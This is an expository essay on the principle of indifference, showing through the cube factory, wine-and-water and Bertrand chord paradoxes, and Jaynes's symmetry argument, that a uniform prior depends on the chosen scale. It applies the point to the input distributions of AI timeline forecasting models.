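# The principle of indifference and why uniform priors depend on the choice of scale

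## Probability under ignorance and its use in AI forecasts

The principle of indifference says that if nothing we know favours one possibility over another, we should give them equal probability, so each side of a coin gets one half and each face of a die gets one sixth. The idea is about as old as probability theory, and philosophers and statisticians have argued over it for well over a century. Most of the difficulty comes from continuous quantities, such as a length, a speed or a date, because probability spread evenly over one way of measuring a quantity can be uneven over another. AI forecasters face the same problem whenever they have to assign probabilities to something nobody has measured.

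### Degrees of belief, priors and densities

Probability here means degree of belief, or how confident a person should be given their evidence. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), defined it as a "degree of certainty", a fraction of complete certainty. He thought that causes determine the fall of a die and tomorrow's weather just as firmly as they determine an eclipse. People regard only the eclipse as necessary because astronomers have learned to compute it. Before that, people thought eclipses, too, might or might not happen. So two people with different information can hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), similarly wrote that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

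Philosophers disagree about how far evidence dictates the right degree of belief. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that probable inferences can be objectively valid, much as logical ones are. Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), set out to replace Keynes's theory with a logic of partial belief, which mainly requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. On Keynes's view it makes sense to look for the correct probabilities to hold when there is almost no evidence, but Ramsey's view allows that there may be none.

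A prior is the probability distribution a person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and updating is revising it in light of that evidence. Suppose a courier firm promises a parcel between noon and 4 p.m., and the customer has no idea when in that window it will come. A uniform prior gives each of the four hours a probability of 1/4. The probability of arrival at any exact instant is zero, so a continuous quantity needs a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. The customer's density is a horizontal line at a height of 0.25 per hour, and the probability of arrival between 1:00 and 2:30 is 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. The line's height is not itself a probability, and it changes with the unit of time. If the customer measures time in days, the window is 1/6 of a day long and the height is 6 per day, but the area under the line is still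 1.

Now let 1 p.m. pass with no parcel. The customer strikes out the first hour, which leaves an area of 0.75, and scales up what remains so that the total is 1 again. The line now stands at one third per hour over the last three hours. Evidence that rules nothing out works through Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid E) = \frac{p(x)\,P(E \mid x)}{\int p(u)\,P(E \mid u)\,du}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each value *x* by the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if *x* were the true value, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Suppose the firm had texted at noon that the van was running on time, and that it sends this message three times as often before an arrival in the first two hours as before a later one. The flat prior density of 0.25 then becomes 0.375 before 2 p.m. and 0.125 after it. The prior matters a lot when the only evidence is one text message,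 but it would usually hardly matter with a great deal of evidence.

### The principle and its origins

Keynes (1921) gave the principle of indifference its name and usual statement in *A Treatise on Probability*. Under the principle, if we know of no reason to ascribe one of several alternatives to a subject rather than another, the alternatives have equal probability relative to that knowledge. The qualification "relative to that knowledge" matters because the principle concerns what someone should believe. It does not guarantee that a real die will show each face equally often.

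Keynes coined the name "principle of indifference" because he found the older one, the Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason, "clumsy and unsatisfactory". He credited the rule itself to Bernoulli. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history by an unnamed author, instead credits Johannes von Kries with first stating it as a principle, in 1886, and with giving it the older name. According to this history, Bernoulli argued only about particular cases, his nephew Daniel came closer to a general statement in 1738, and Laplace left the idea mostly implicit in his definition of probability.

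Bernoulli's example of a die shows how the principle works. Each face is one case, and because the faces are alike and the weight is uniform, there is no reason for one face to turn up more readily than another. Laplace's method was to reduce the problem to cases that we are "equally undecided about", count those that favour the event, and divide by the total number of cases. A six therefore has probability 1/6, and an even number 3/6. If one case happened three times as easily as another, Bernoulli counted it as three cases. On a loaded die where a six is three times as easy to roll as any other face, there are eight cases in all, and a six has probability 3/8.

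The principle of indifference is less mechanical than it looks in the die example, because finding "no known reason" to favour one outcome requires a judgement about what bears on the outcome. Each face of a die has a different number of pips, so to apply the principle we must first judge that the pips are irrelevant to how the die falls. Keynes illustrated this with an urn of black and white balls. Ordinarily we treat colour as no reason to expect one ball over another. But if someone draws the balls out with a magnet, and the black ones are iron and the white ones tin, colour is a very good reason.

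Listing the cases also takes judgement. Laplace called judging whether cases are equally possible one of the most delicate points of the theory, and illustrated it with two tosses of a coin. There are four equally possible sequences, three of which contain a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. Someone who stops tossing at the first head might list three outcomes (a head at once, a tail and then a head, two tails), treat them as equally possible and get 2/3. With a coin, we know enough about the mechanism to see that these three outcomes are not equally possible.

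Keynes considered a book whose colour we have no evidence about. The principle of indifference seems to give "the book is red" a probability of 1/2, because the claim is either true or false. By the same reasoning it gives 1/2 to "the book is black" and to "the book is blue", but three mutually exclusive claims cannot each have a probability of 1/2. Keynes's deeper objection was that some probabilities cannot be compared, and in those cases having no reason to call one greater does not make them equal. He kept the principle only as a necessary condition, so that two propositions cannot be equally probable while we have any ground for discriminating between them. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, notes that the principle still has no rigorous formulation within ordinary probability theory, where it remains a rule of thumb, and constructs a system of inductive logic to give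 it one.

Bernoulli did not expect the counting of cases to work far beyond games of chance, because no one could count the diseases that may kill a man or say how much more easily plague kills than dropsy. He recommended observation instead. If 200 out of 300 people of the same age and constitution as Titius died within ten years, then Titius is twice as likely to die in the next ten years as to survive them. But this method requires similar past cases, and forecasters have no earlier arrivals of advanced AI to count.

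### What goes into an AI forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters make this definition precise in different ways, so a forecast date means little without the definition behind it. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the expert panel LEAP requires AI that outperforms top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and that its median date is 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which puts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

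A timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone, such as AGI or, more narrowly, the automation of all coding at a leading company. A takeoff model describes how fast AI improves once AI does much or all of AI research. The AI Futures Model is both. Its simulations of what happens after AI takes over the research range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power becomes available.

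Many of these models use compute as an input, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use, usually to train an AI model. Compute varies so widely that forecasters count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP is two orders of magnitude. Algorithms also improve, so the same hardware achieves more each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold. Together they raise effective compute 13-fold a year, a little over one order of magnitude.

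*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a small timeline model with three inputs. The model is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AGI companies. In the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when an "Automated Coder" arrives. That is the point at which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

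But Kokotajlo was unsure of all three numbers. With a doubling time of 4 months, the same calculation gives January 2028, and with 8 months it gives June 2029. A Monte Carlo model repeats the calculation many times with different inputs. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input, and in each run the computer draws one value from each distribution and calculates the date. The resulting dates form a distribution, whose median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

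Each run of METR's model draws values for eight parameters from triangular distributions. The density of a triangular distribution rises linearly from a lower limit to a peak, then falls linearly to an upper limit. Each run projects the share of AI research tasks that AI can do over time, and the median date at which that share passes 99% is in 2032. More runs would make the distribution of dates smoother but add no information about the inputs, because the model only calculates what the chosen input distributions imply.

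Such a curve is a density over dates, so probability is again the area under it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. These are the forecasters' overall judgements, reached by adjusting the model's output, and they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Each forecaster puts 80% of the area between his two dates, but Kokotajlo's dates are 39 months apart and Lifland's are more than 43 years apart. Kokotajlo's curve is therefore on average about 13 times as high between his dates as Lifland's is between his.

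Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, and they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched that figure for November 2026. The customer did the same thing when striking out the first hour, but here the possibilities being ruled out were simulated histories. Among the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that makes even the best human researchers unnecessary was February 2027. Also requiring the multiplier to have been 1.2 in May moved the forecasts later again.

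Even the most aggressive of the earlier model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more by that month. The revised median is therefore based on the upper tail of the prior, and the shape of that tail depends heavily on the input distributions the modellers chose.

Those choices often rest on guesswork. The AI Futures Project grounds only some of its values in data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. METR calls its ranges educated guesses, based on other models and asking around. One range concerns how readily gains in software turn into automation. The equations contain a speed, *v*, but METR put a triangular distribution on 1/*v* and points out that *v* itself is then not triangular. Another modeller might have put the triangular distribution on *v* instead.

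A modeller who knows little about an input and gives it a uniform prior must choose which quantity the prior is uniform over. For the arrival of AGI, this could be calendar years, the research effort still needed, the logarithm of the compute required, or effective compute. For the pace of progress, it could be the doubling time or the growth rate.

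## Why a distribution uniform over one quantity is not uniform over another

### The cube factory

A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about their sizes. Bas van Fraassen (1989) used this example in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, to show how the principle of indifference contradicts itself. If we spread probability evenly over the side, from 0 to 2 cm, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But we could just as well describe each cube by the area of one face, which runs from 0 to 4 cm². A side of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 cm², so an even spread over area gives 1/4. The volume runs from 0 to 8 cm³, and an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

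These three answers are to the same question, because a cube's side length determines its face area and volume. The cubes with sides of at most 1 cm are exactly those with face areas of at most 1 cm² and volumes of at most 1 cm³. The evidence is also the same in each case, and it gives us no more reason to favour one volume over another than to favour one side length over another.

A distribution uniform over a cube's side length is not uniform over its volume, because equal steps in side length produce unequal steps in volume. Sides from 0 to 1 cm give volumes from 0 to 1 cm³, while sides from 1 to 2 cm give volumes from 1 to 8 cm³. If both ranges of side length get the same probability, the first 1 cm³ of volume gets as much probability as the next 7 cm³.

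More generally, if we spread probability evenly over the *n*th power of the side, the chance of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2ⁿ. With *n* = 10 that is about 1 in 1,000, and with *n* = 0.1 it is 93%. By choosing *n* we can get any probability between 0 and 1. Keynes made the general point in *A Treatise on Probability* that wherever we cut a range in two, some function of the quantity makes the two parts equal in length, and so equally probable. Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century puzzle about a random chord of a circle has the same structure.

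### The change-of-variables formula

A general formula converts a density on one scale into a density on another. Suppose *x* has density *p*ₓ, and let *y* be a function of *x* that always rises or always falls. A very short interval of width *dx* around *x* then corresponds to a short interval of width *dy* around *y*. Both intervals contain the same possibilities, so they have the same probability, and *p*ᵧ(*y*) *dy* = *p*ₓ(*x*) *dx*. Dividing by *dy* gives the change-of-variables formula:

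$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

The absolute value bars remove the minus sign that appears when *y* falls as *x* rises. The factor inside them is the width of *x* that corresponds to one unit of *y*, and it usually varies with *y*. Where the change of scale stretches an interval, the same probability covers a greater width, so the density drops.

We can use the formula to see what "uniform over volume" implies about sides. The volume *v* = *s*³ has a flat density of 1/8 per cm³. A small change in side changes the volume by 3*s*² times as much, so the density over sides is

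$$p_S(s) = \frac{1}{8}\times 3s^2 = \frac{3s^2}{8}$$

This density rises from zero at *s* = 0 to 1.5 per centimetre at *s* = 2. The area under it from 0 to 1 is 1/8, which matches the probability that the volume is below 1 cm³. Half the probability lies above a side of 1.59 cm. The side has a 14% chance of being between 1.9 and 2 cm, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1 cm. A uniform distribution over volume therefore makes long sides much more probable than short ones.

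A prior that is uniform over the side is likewise not uniform over the volume. The density over volumes is 1/(6*v*^(2/3)), which grows without limit as the volume approaches zero, and half the probability falls on the smallest eighth of the volume range. So neither prior is neutral about both side and volume, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Lists of possibilities

The same thing happens with a finite list, where the choice is how finely to divide the possibilities. If the list for Keynes's book of unknown colour is "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2. If the list contains *n* colours, red gets 1/*n*, so with ten colours the probability of "not red" is 9/10. Keynes gave a similar example with countries. Someone who knows nothing about populations has no reason to think a man likelier to live in Great Britain than in France, or in Ireland than in France.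 If these are the only candidates, the British Isles get 2/3. If the list is instead the British Isles and France, the British Isles get 1/2. Keynes did not think that the number of subdivisions we happen to know by name was evidence about how many people live in them.

Always using the finest available list of outcomes, as Laplace did with his two coin tosses, may not solve the problem. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we may not know whether anyone tossed the coins. If two rare coins are in a collector's display case, the collector may well have turned up one head and one tail so that visitors can see both sides.

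Sometimes two equally fine-grained ways of dividing the same possibilities conflict. Norton arranges 13 squares in a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and supposes that someone has picked one square. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom get 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the diamond looks the same turned on its side, so there is the same reason to treat the five columns as equally probable, which gives the middle column only 1/5. No assignment of probabilities to the squares can make both the rows and the columns equally probable.

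Whether we learn from experience can also depend on which possibilities we treat as equally probable. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, imagines a world of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. Suppose every raven is black or white, and every assignment of colours to the 1,000 birds is equally probable. Then each of the 900 unseen ravens is still as likely to be white as black, and the chance that they are all black is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰. Suppose instead that every *number* of black ravens from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable. If the 100 birds were a random sample, Bayes' rule gives a chance of 101/1,001, or about 10%, that all the ravens are black. Both priors are uniform, but the observed ravens are evidence about the rest only under the prior over numbers.

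A continuous quantity has no finest list of possibilities, because we can divide any interval again. Norton returns to the colour of the book to show this. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so a uniform distribution over wavelength gives the band from 400 to 500 nanometres a probability of 1/3. Physicists also describe light by its frequency, which runs from about 430 to 750 terahertz for visible light. The same band covers frequencies from 600 to 750 terahertz, so a uniform distribution over frequency gives it a probability of 150/320, or about 47%.

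### Density, wine and water

Several of the best-known examples use two quantities that are inversely proportional, as wavelength and frequency are. Keynes took one from von Kries. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance, meaning its volume per unit of mass, is between 1 and 3. By the principle of indifference, it is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. The density of the substance is the reciprocal of its specific volume, so it is between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to be above 2/3 as below. But a density of 2/3 is a specific volume of 1½, so the specific volume is as likely to be between 1 and 1½ as between 1½ and 3. The chance that it is between 1 and 2 is then 3/4 instead of 1/2.

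Keynes thought the problem came from how we assign numbers to such qualities. We can order substances from most to least tightly packed and assign each a number, but many sequences of numbers would keep the same order. Specific volume is one convention and density is another. Equal gaps between the numbers need not correspond to equal gaps in the quality itself, so he saw no reason to treat equal numerical intervals as equally probable.

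The mathematician Richard von Mises devised the most famous reciprocal example, about a glass containing a mixture of wine and water. Suppose we know only that there is at most three times as much of either liquid as of the other, so the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. What is the chance that there is at most twice as much wine as water? If the ratio of wine to water is uniform, the chance is

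$$\frac{2-\tfrac13}{3-\tfrac13}=\frac58$$

The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and at most twice as much wine as water means that this ratio is at least 1/2. If it is uniform, the chance is

$$\frac{3-\tfrac12}{3-\tfrac13}=\frac{15}{16}$$

The two uniform distributions give different probabilities that there is more wine than water. On the wine-to-water scale, mixtures with more wine run from 1 to 3, which is three quarters of the scale's length, while those with more water run only from 1/3 to 1. A uniform distribution over this ratio therefore gives a 75% probability that there is more wine. A uniform distribution over the water-to-wine ratio gives a 75% probability that there is more water, although we know exactly the same about both liquids.

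Here we can at least treat the two liquids alike by using wine's share of the whole mixture. The share lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and a uniform distribution over it gives each liquid an even chance of being the larger part. The answer to the original question is then 5/6, which differs from both earlier answers. But the logarithm of the ratio also treats the liquids alike and gives 0.82, so symmetry between wine and water narrows the choice of quantity but does not determine it.

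### Which changes of scale matter

A uniform distribution stays uniform only if the factor |*dx*/*dy*| is the same everywhere, which requires the new quantity to be a linear function of the old one, *y* = *ax* + *b*. Changes of unit and changes of origin both have this form. The probabilities therefore stay the same if we measure the cubes in inches instead of centimetres, switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or count years from 1900 instead of from today. They also stay the same if we use a cube's whole surface area instead of the area of one face, since the former is always six times the latter.

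A distribution that is uniform over a power, reciprocal, logarithm or exponential of a quantity gives different probabilities from one that is uniform over the quantity itself. Suppose an unknown *x* lies between 1 and 10. Each row of the table shows a distribution uniform over a different function of *x*, and the other columns show what it implies for *x*.

| Uniform over | Density over *x* is proportional to | Median of *x* | Chance that *x* is at most 2 |
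|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, or any *ax* + *b* | a constant | 5.5 | 11% |
| *x*² | *x* | 7.1 | 3% |
| ln *x* | 1/*x* | 3.2 | 30% |
| 1/*x* | 1/*x*² | 1.8 | 56% |
| e to the power *x* | e to the power *x* | 9.3 | 0.02% |

Compared with a distribution uniform over *x*, one uniform over the square or exponential of *x* puts more probability near the top of the range, and one uniform over the logarithm or reciprocal puts more near the bottom. The chance that *x* is at most 2 varies from about 1 in 5,000 to better than even, although the distribution in every row is uniform over some function of *x*.

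The choice of scale matters little when the range is narrow. If Keynes's substance had a specific volume between 1.00 and 1.02, a uniform distribution over specific volume would put 50% of the probability on specific volumes below 1.01, and a uniform distribution over density would put 50.5% there. The difference is small because the curve relating the two quantities is almost straight over such a short range. The choice matters most when we know so little that the largest value we consider possible is many times the smallest.

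### The log-uniform distribution

A log-uniform distribution is uniform over the logarithm of a quantity, so every tenfold step gets the same probability. If *x* lies between *a* and *b*, the chance that it is between *c* and *d* is

$$P(c \le x \le d)=\frac{\ln(d/c)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

This distribution is uniform over the logarithm of *x*, and it remains so when *x* is raised to a power or replaced by its reciprocal, two changes that make an ordinary uniform distribution non-uniform. Raising *x* to the power *n* multiplies its logarithm by *n*, taking the reciprocal multiplies the logarithm by −1, and a uniform quantity multiplied by a constant is still uniform. Van Fraassen applied this to cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm. The chance of a side below 2 cm is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.631. The face areas lie between 1 and 9 cm², and the chance of an area below 4 cm² is ln 4/ln 9, which is also 0.631.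 For the mixture with ratios between 1/3 and 3, the answer is 0.82 whichever liquid comes first in the ratio.

There is also a positive argument for using the log-uniform density. Lengths, masses and volumes have a natural zero, and sliding the scale downwards can make them negative, which changing the unit never does. So van Fraassen asks what we should do if the unit is the only thing that does not matter. We then want a density that gives an interval the same weight after we multiply both its ends by any positive number *k*. This means that *p*(*x*) = *k* × *p*(*kx*) for every *k*, and setting *x* = 1 gives *p*(*k*) = *p*(1)/*k*, so the density must be proportional to 1/*x*. By a similar argument, if the origin does not matter, the density must be flat.

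Adding a constant to *x* does not preserve a log-uniform distribution, because the logarithm of *x* + *c* is not a straight-line function of the logarithm of *x*. Suppose an event will happen between 1 and 100 days from now. If the wait is log-uniform, the chance that the event happens within 10 days is 50%. If we count the wait from ten days ago instead, it lasts between 11 and 110 days. Happening within 10 days from now then means a wait of at most 20 days, and a log-uniform distribution over the new range gives that a probability of only 26%. A uniform distribution would give the same probability from either starting day.

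Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that wine and water run into this problem. In his version, the glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 cc is water. If the ratio of wine to water is log-uniform, the probability is 0.5. But the size of the glass was as arbitrary as the size of the cubes, so we could equally make water's share of the total log-uniform, which gives 0.267. Using wine's share instead gives 0.733. The results differ because the amount of liquid per cc of water is the amount of wine per cc of water plus 1, and adding a constant to a log-uniform quantity does not give another log-uniform quantity. Van Fraassen concluded that the repair fails once a problem involves both adding and multiplying. No other density can replace the log-uniform one, because it is the only density that does not depend on the unit.

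The answers also depend on the bounds of the distribution. A log-uniform distribution cannot have a lower bound of zero, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity there, so the original cube factory has no log-uniform answer. If the smallest possible side is 1 mm and the largest is 2 cm, the log-uniform chance of a side of at most 1 cm is 77%. Lowering the smallest side to 0.1 mm raises the chance to 87%, and lowering it to 0.001 mm raises it to 93%. The chance approaches 100% as the smallest side approaches zero. A uniform distribution over sides is much less sensitive to the lower bound than the log-uniform distribution, but more sensitive to the upper one. If the smallest side is 1 mm and the largest increases from 2 cm to 20 cm, the uniform answer falls from 47% to 5%, and the log-uniform answer from 77% to 43%.

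Without bounds, the total area under 1/*x* is infinite, so the prior is improper and yields a probability distribution only when combined with suitable data.

### Every continuous distribution is uniform over something

So far each distribution has been uniform over some familiar quantity. In fact *every* continuous distribution is uniform over some quantity, which we can find by calculating the distribution's own cumulative probability. For each value *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the unknown *X* is at most *x*. As *x* increases, *F* rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Pick any number *u* between 0 and 1, and let *x*ᵤ be the largest value at which *F* equals *u*. Then *F*(*X*) is at most *u* exactly when *X* is at most *x*ᵤ, so

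$$P(F(X)\le u)=P(X\le x_u)=F(x_u)=u$$

A quantity is uniform between 0 and 1 if, for every *u* between 0 and 1, it has probability *u* of being at most *u*. So *F*(*X*) is uniform, whatever the shape of *X*'s distribution.

Examination marks may bunch around the middle or near the top, but if we replace each mark with the percentage of candidates who did no better, a tenth of the candidates fall in each tenth of the new scale (ignoring ties). In the cube factory, the same replacement turns the side length *s*, which has density 3*s*²/8, into its cumulative probability, *s*³/8. This is the cube's volume as a fraction of the largest possible volume, which is the quantity we originally made uniform.

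We can also start from an opinion and look for the scale that makes it uniform. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the factory's cubes are tiny, with sides under 1 mm. A uniform distribution over the side raised to the power 0.035 gives almost exactly that probability. Someone who is nearly sure that the cubes are close to 2 cm can use a very high power instead. Both can truthfully call their priors uniform, so we can't tell what someone believes from the word "uniform" unless they also name the quantity. Some philosophers reply that certain descriptions are more natural than others, and nobody measures cubes by the 0.035th power of the side. But any such reason for preferring one quantity has to come from outside the mathematics of uniform distributions.

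Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, examines whether we can avoid choosing a distribution by averaging over all of them. Suppose we cut the range into cells of equal length and select a distribution at random by a method that treats the cells as interchangeable. Each cell must then receive the same probability on average. This holds however finely we cut the range, so the average is exactly the uniform distribution. The result does not depend on which distributions we include or how we weight them, provided that the method does not favour any cell.

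The average depends on which quantity we divide into cells of equal length. It gives a side of at most 1 cm a probability of 1/2 if we divide the range of sides, but 1/8 if we divide the range of volumes. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability measure can be unaffected both by shuffling equal cells and by arbitrary changes to the lengths of intervals. Shuffling forces the average to be uniform, and stretching a uniform distribution unevenly makes it non-uniform. A companion article, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), concludes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". Sassoli de Bianchi thinks the notion of size must come from a physical description of whatever varies at random, which for the cubes would mean finding out how the factory makes them.

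## Bertrand's random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known paradox of indifference in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. He found three answers, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, each by spreading probability evenly. In the cube factory, we obviously have to choose between side, area and volume. The choice is harder to notice here because the question seems to be only about chords.

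### Three ways to choose a chord

Let the circle have radius 1. A chord whose midpoint is a distance *r* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *r*²), and the midpoint of each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre. So a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre.

The first method is to pick the chord's two endpoints at random. Once we have one endpoint, we can turn the triangle so that a corner sits on it. The three corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other endpoint falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

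We could instead pick a radius, choose a point at random along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius at right angles at that point. The chord is long if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

Or we could pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The midpoints of long chords fill an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

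All three methods make every direction equally likely and differ only in the distribution of the distance *r*. *Intersections of random chords of a circle* (2025) gives the cumulative probabilities for the second and third methods. Those for the first follow because *r* is the sine of the angle between the chord and the radius at its endpoint.

| Method | Uniform over | Chance that the distance is at most *r* | Chance of a long chord |
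|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | the angle at the endpoint | (2/π) arcsin *r* | 1/3 |
| Random distance | *r* | *r* | 1/2 |
| Random midpoint | *r*² | *r*² | 1/4 |

The second and third methods give different answers for the same reason that a uniform distribution over a cube's side length differs from one over its face area. Other methods are also possible. Swanson argues that indifference requires only that turning the circle should not change the probabilities, and proves that this requirement is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

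*A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) answers the objection that Bertrand's methods choose points and angles rather than chords. It uses finite sets of chords in which every chord is equally probable. If we mark 300 evenly spaced points on the circumference and list every chord that joins two of them, we get 44,850 chords, of which 33% are long. If we take 300 directions and list 100 evenly spaced parallel chords in each, we get 30,000 chords, of which 50% are long. So even when we pick directly from a list of chords, the probability of a long one depends on which chords we list.

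Bertrand's own verdict was that none of the three answers is false, none is exact, and the question is badly posed.

### Jaynes's symmetry argument

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that the question has only one answer, 1/2. He thought physicists needed the principle of indifference. James Clerk Maxwell had used it to predict the viscosity of gases without data on how often molecules have particular positions and speeds, and experiments confirmed the prediction. In Jaynes's view, the mistake was to apply the principle to events, such as a chord's midpoint falling in a particular place, where intuition is unreliable. He instead applied it to whole problems, requiring that we assign the same probabilities in two problems if we know the same things in both.

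Bertrand did not specify which way the observer is facing or the circle's size or position. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when we rotate, rescale or shift the circle. As an example, he imagined long straws falling on a floor with a circle drawn on it.

The first step requires symmetry under rotation. Two observers who face in different directions have the same information, so the probability that a chord's midpoint lands in a small region can depend on the region's distance from the centre but not on its direction. All three of Bertrand's methods satisfy this requirement.

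Next comes size. Let *G*(*r*) be the probability that the midpoint is within *r* of the centre of a circle of radius 1, and draw a smaller circle of radius *a* around the same centre. A straw that crosses the smaller circle makes a chord of both circles, and the two chords have the same midpoint. Among these straws, the proportion whose midpoint is within a fraction *r* of the smaller radius is *G*(*ar*)/*G*(*a*). But someone who sees only the smaller circle faces the same problem as someone who sees only the larger one, so this proportion must equal *G*(*r*). That gives

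$$G(ar) = G(a)\,G(r)$$

The solutions are the powers *G*(*r*) = *r*^*q*, where *q* is any positive number, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2^*q*. Random distances correspond to *q* = 1 and random midpoints to *q* = 2. Random endpoints do not fit *G*(*r*) = *r*^*q* for any *q*. If the straws' endpoints are uniform on the larger circle, 33% of its chords are long, but 48% of the straws that also cross a circle half as wide make long chords of that smaller circle.

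The last step is to shift the circle slightly while the straws stay where they are. For parallel straws on one side of the centre, a small shift changes every straw's distance from the centre by the same amount. A 1 mm band of these straws therefore stays 1 mm wide but is at a new distance from the centre. It contains the same straws as before, so it must have the same probability. This holds for every band only if equal widths have equal probability at every distance. The density over distance is *q* × *r*^(*q*−1), which is constant only when *q* = 1. With random midpoints the density is 2*r*, so straws are scarce near the centre of the original circle, and they could not also be scarce in the same way near the centre of the shifted one.

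That leaves 1/2. Jaynes pointed out that the shift requirement alone determines the answer, but the answer still had to meet the size requirement. If it hadn't, no distribution would have met all the requirements, and the question would have had no solution.

Henri Poincaré had already applied an invariance argument to random lines in 1912, but it persuaded few later writers. Bertrand never said that his chords should have this invariance, so assuming it looked like another guess about what "random" means. Jaynes tried to avoid this guess by deriving the invariance from the details Bertrand had left unspecified.

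### What the thrown straws tested

Jaynes also tested the answer. He and Charles Tyler tossed broom straws from a standing position at a 5-inch circle on the floor until 128 had landed across it. They sorted the chords into ten groups by length, and the counts matched the predicted distribution very closely. The test was large enough to distinguish between Bertrand's answers, because the three methods predict about 43, 64 and 32 long chords out of 128, and such a count typically varies by only 5 or 6 by chance.

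Jaynes accepted that ignorance cannot make straws fall in any particular way, and that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. His derivation proves that if straws do not follow his distribution, they must produce different distributions on different circles. A person who can't be sure of hitting a 5-inch circle surely lacks the skill to produce different distributions on that circle and another a few inches away. So we should expect his distribution whenever the straws scatter over an area that is large compared with the circle.

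This explains the result well, but it relies on facts about people and straws. The experiment shows that casual throwing has the symmetry Jaynes described, but it can't show that choosing a chord at random means throwing a straw. Jaynes had assumed that at the start, when he wrote that switching to straws did "no violence to the problem".

### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that rotation, rescaling and shifting can support any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how we imagine someone choosing the chord.

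Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and draw the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands inside the circle. If we then shift the circle, a thrown straw would stay on the same line and its chord would get a new midpoint, whereas a dart stays at the same point and becomes the midpoint of a new chord. For the probabilities to stay the same after the shift, the dart must be equally likely to land in equal areas of floor. This requires *q* = 2, so the answer is 1/4.

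Jaynes's point about skill applies equally to throwing darts. Someone who can barely hit the circle with a dart can't favour its centre over its edge, so the darts will land evenly over its area. Two equally clumsy people who know equally little about where the circle is can still produce long chords at different rates if one throws straws and the other throws darts.

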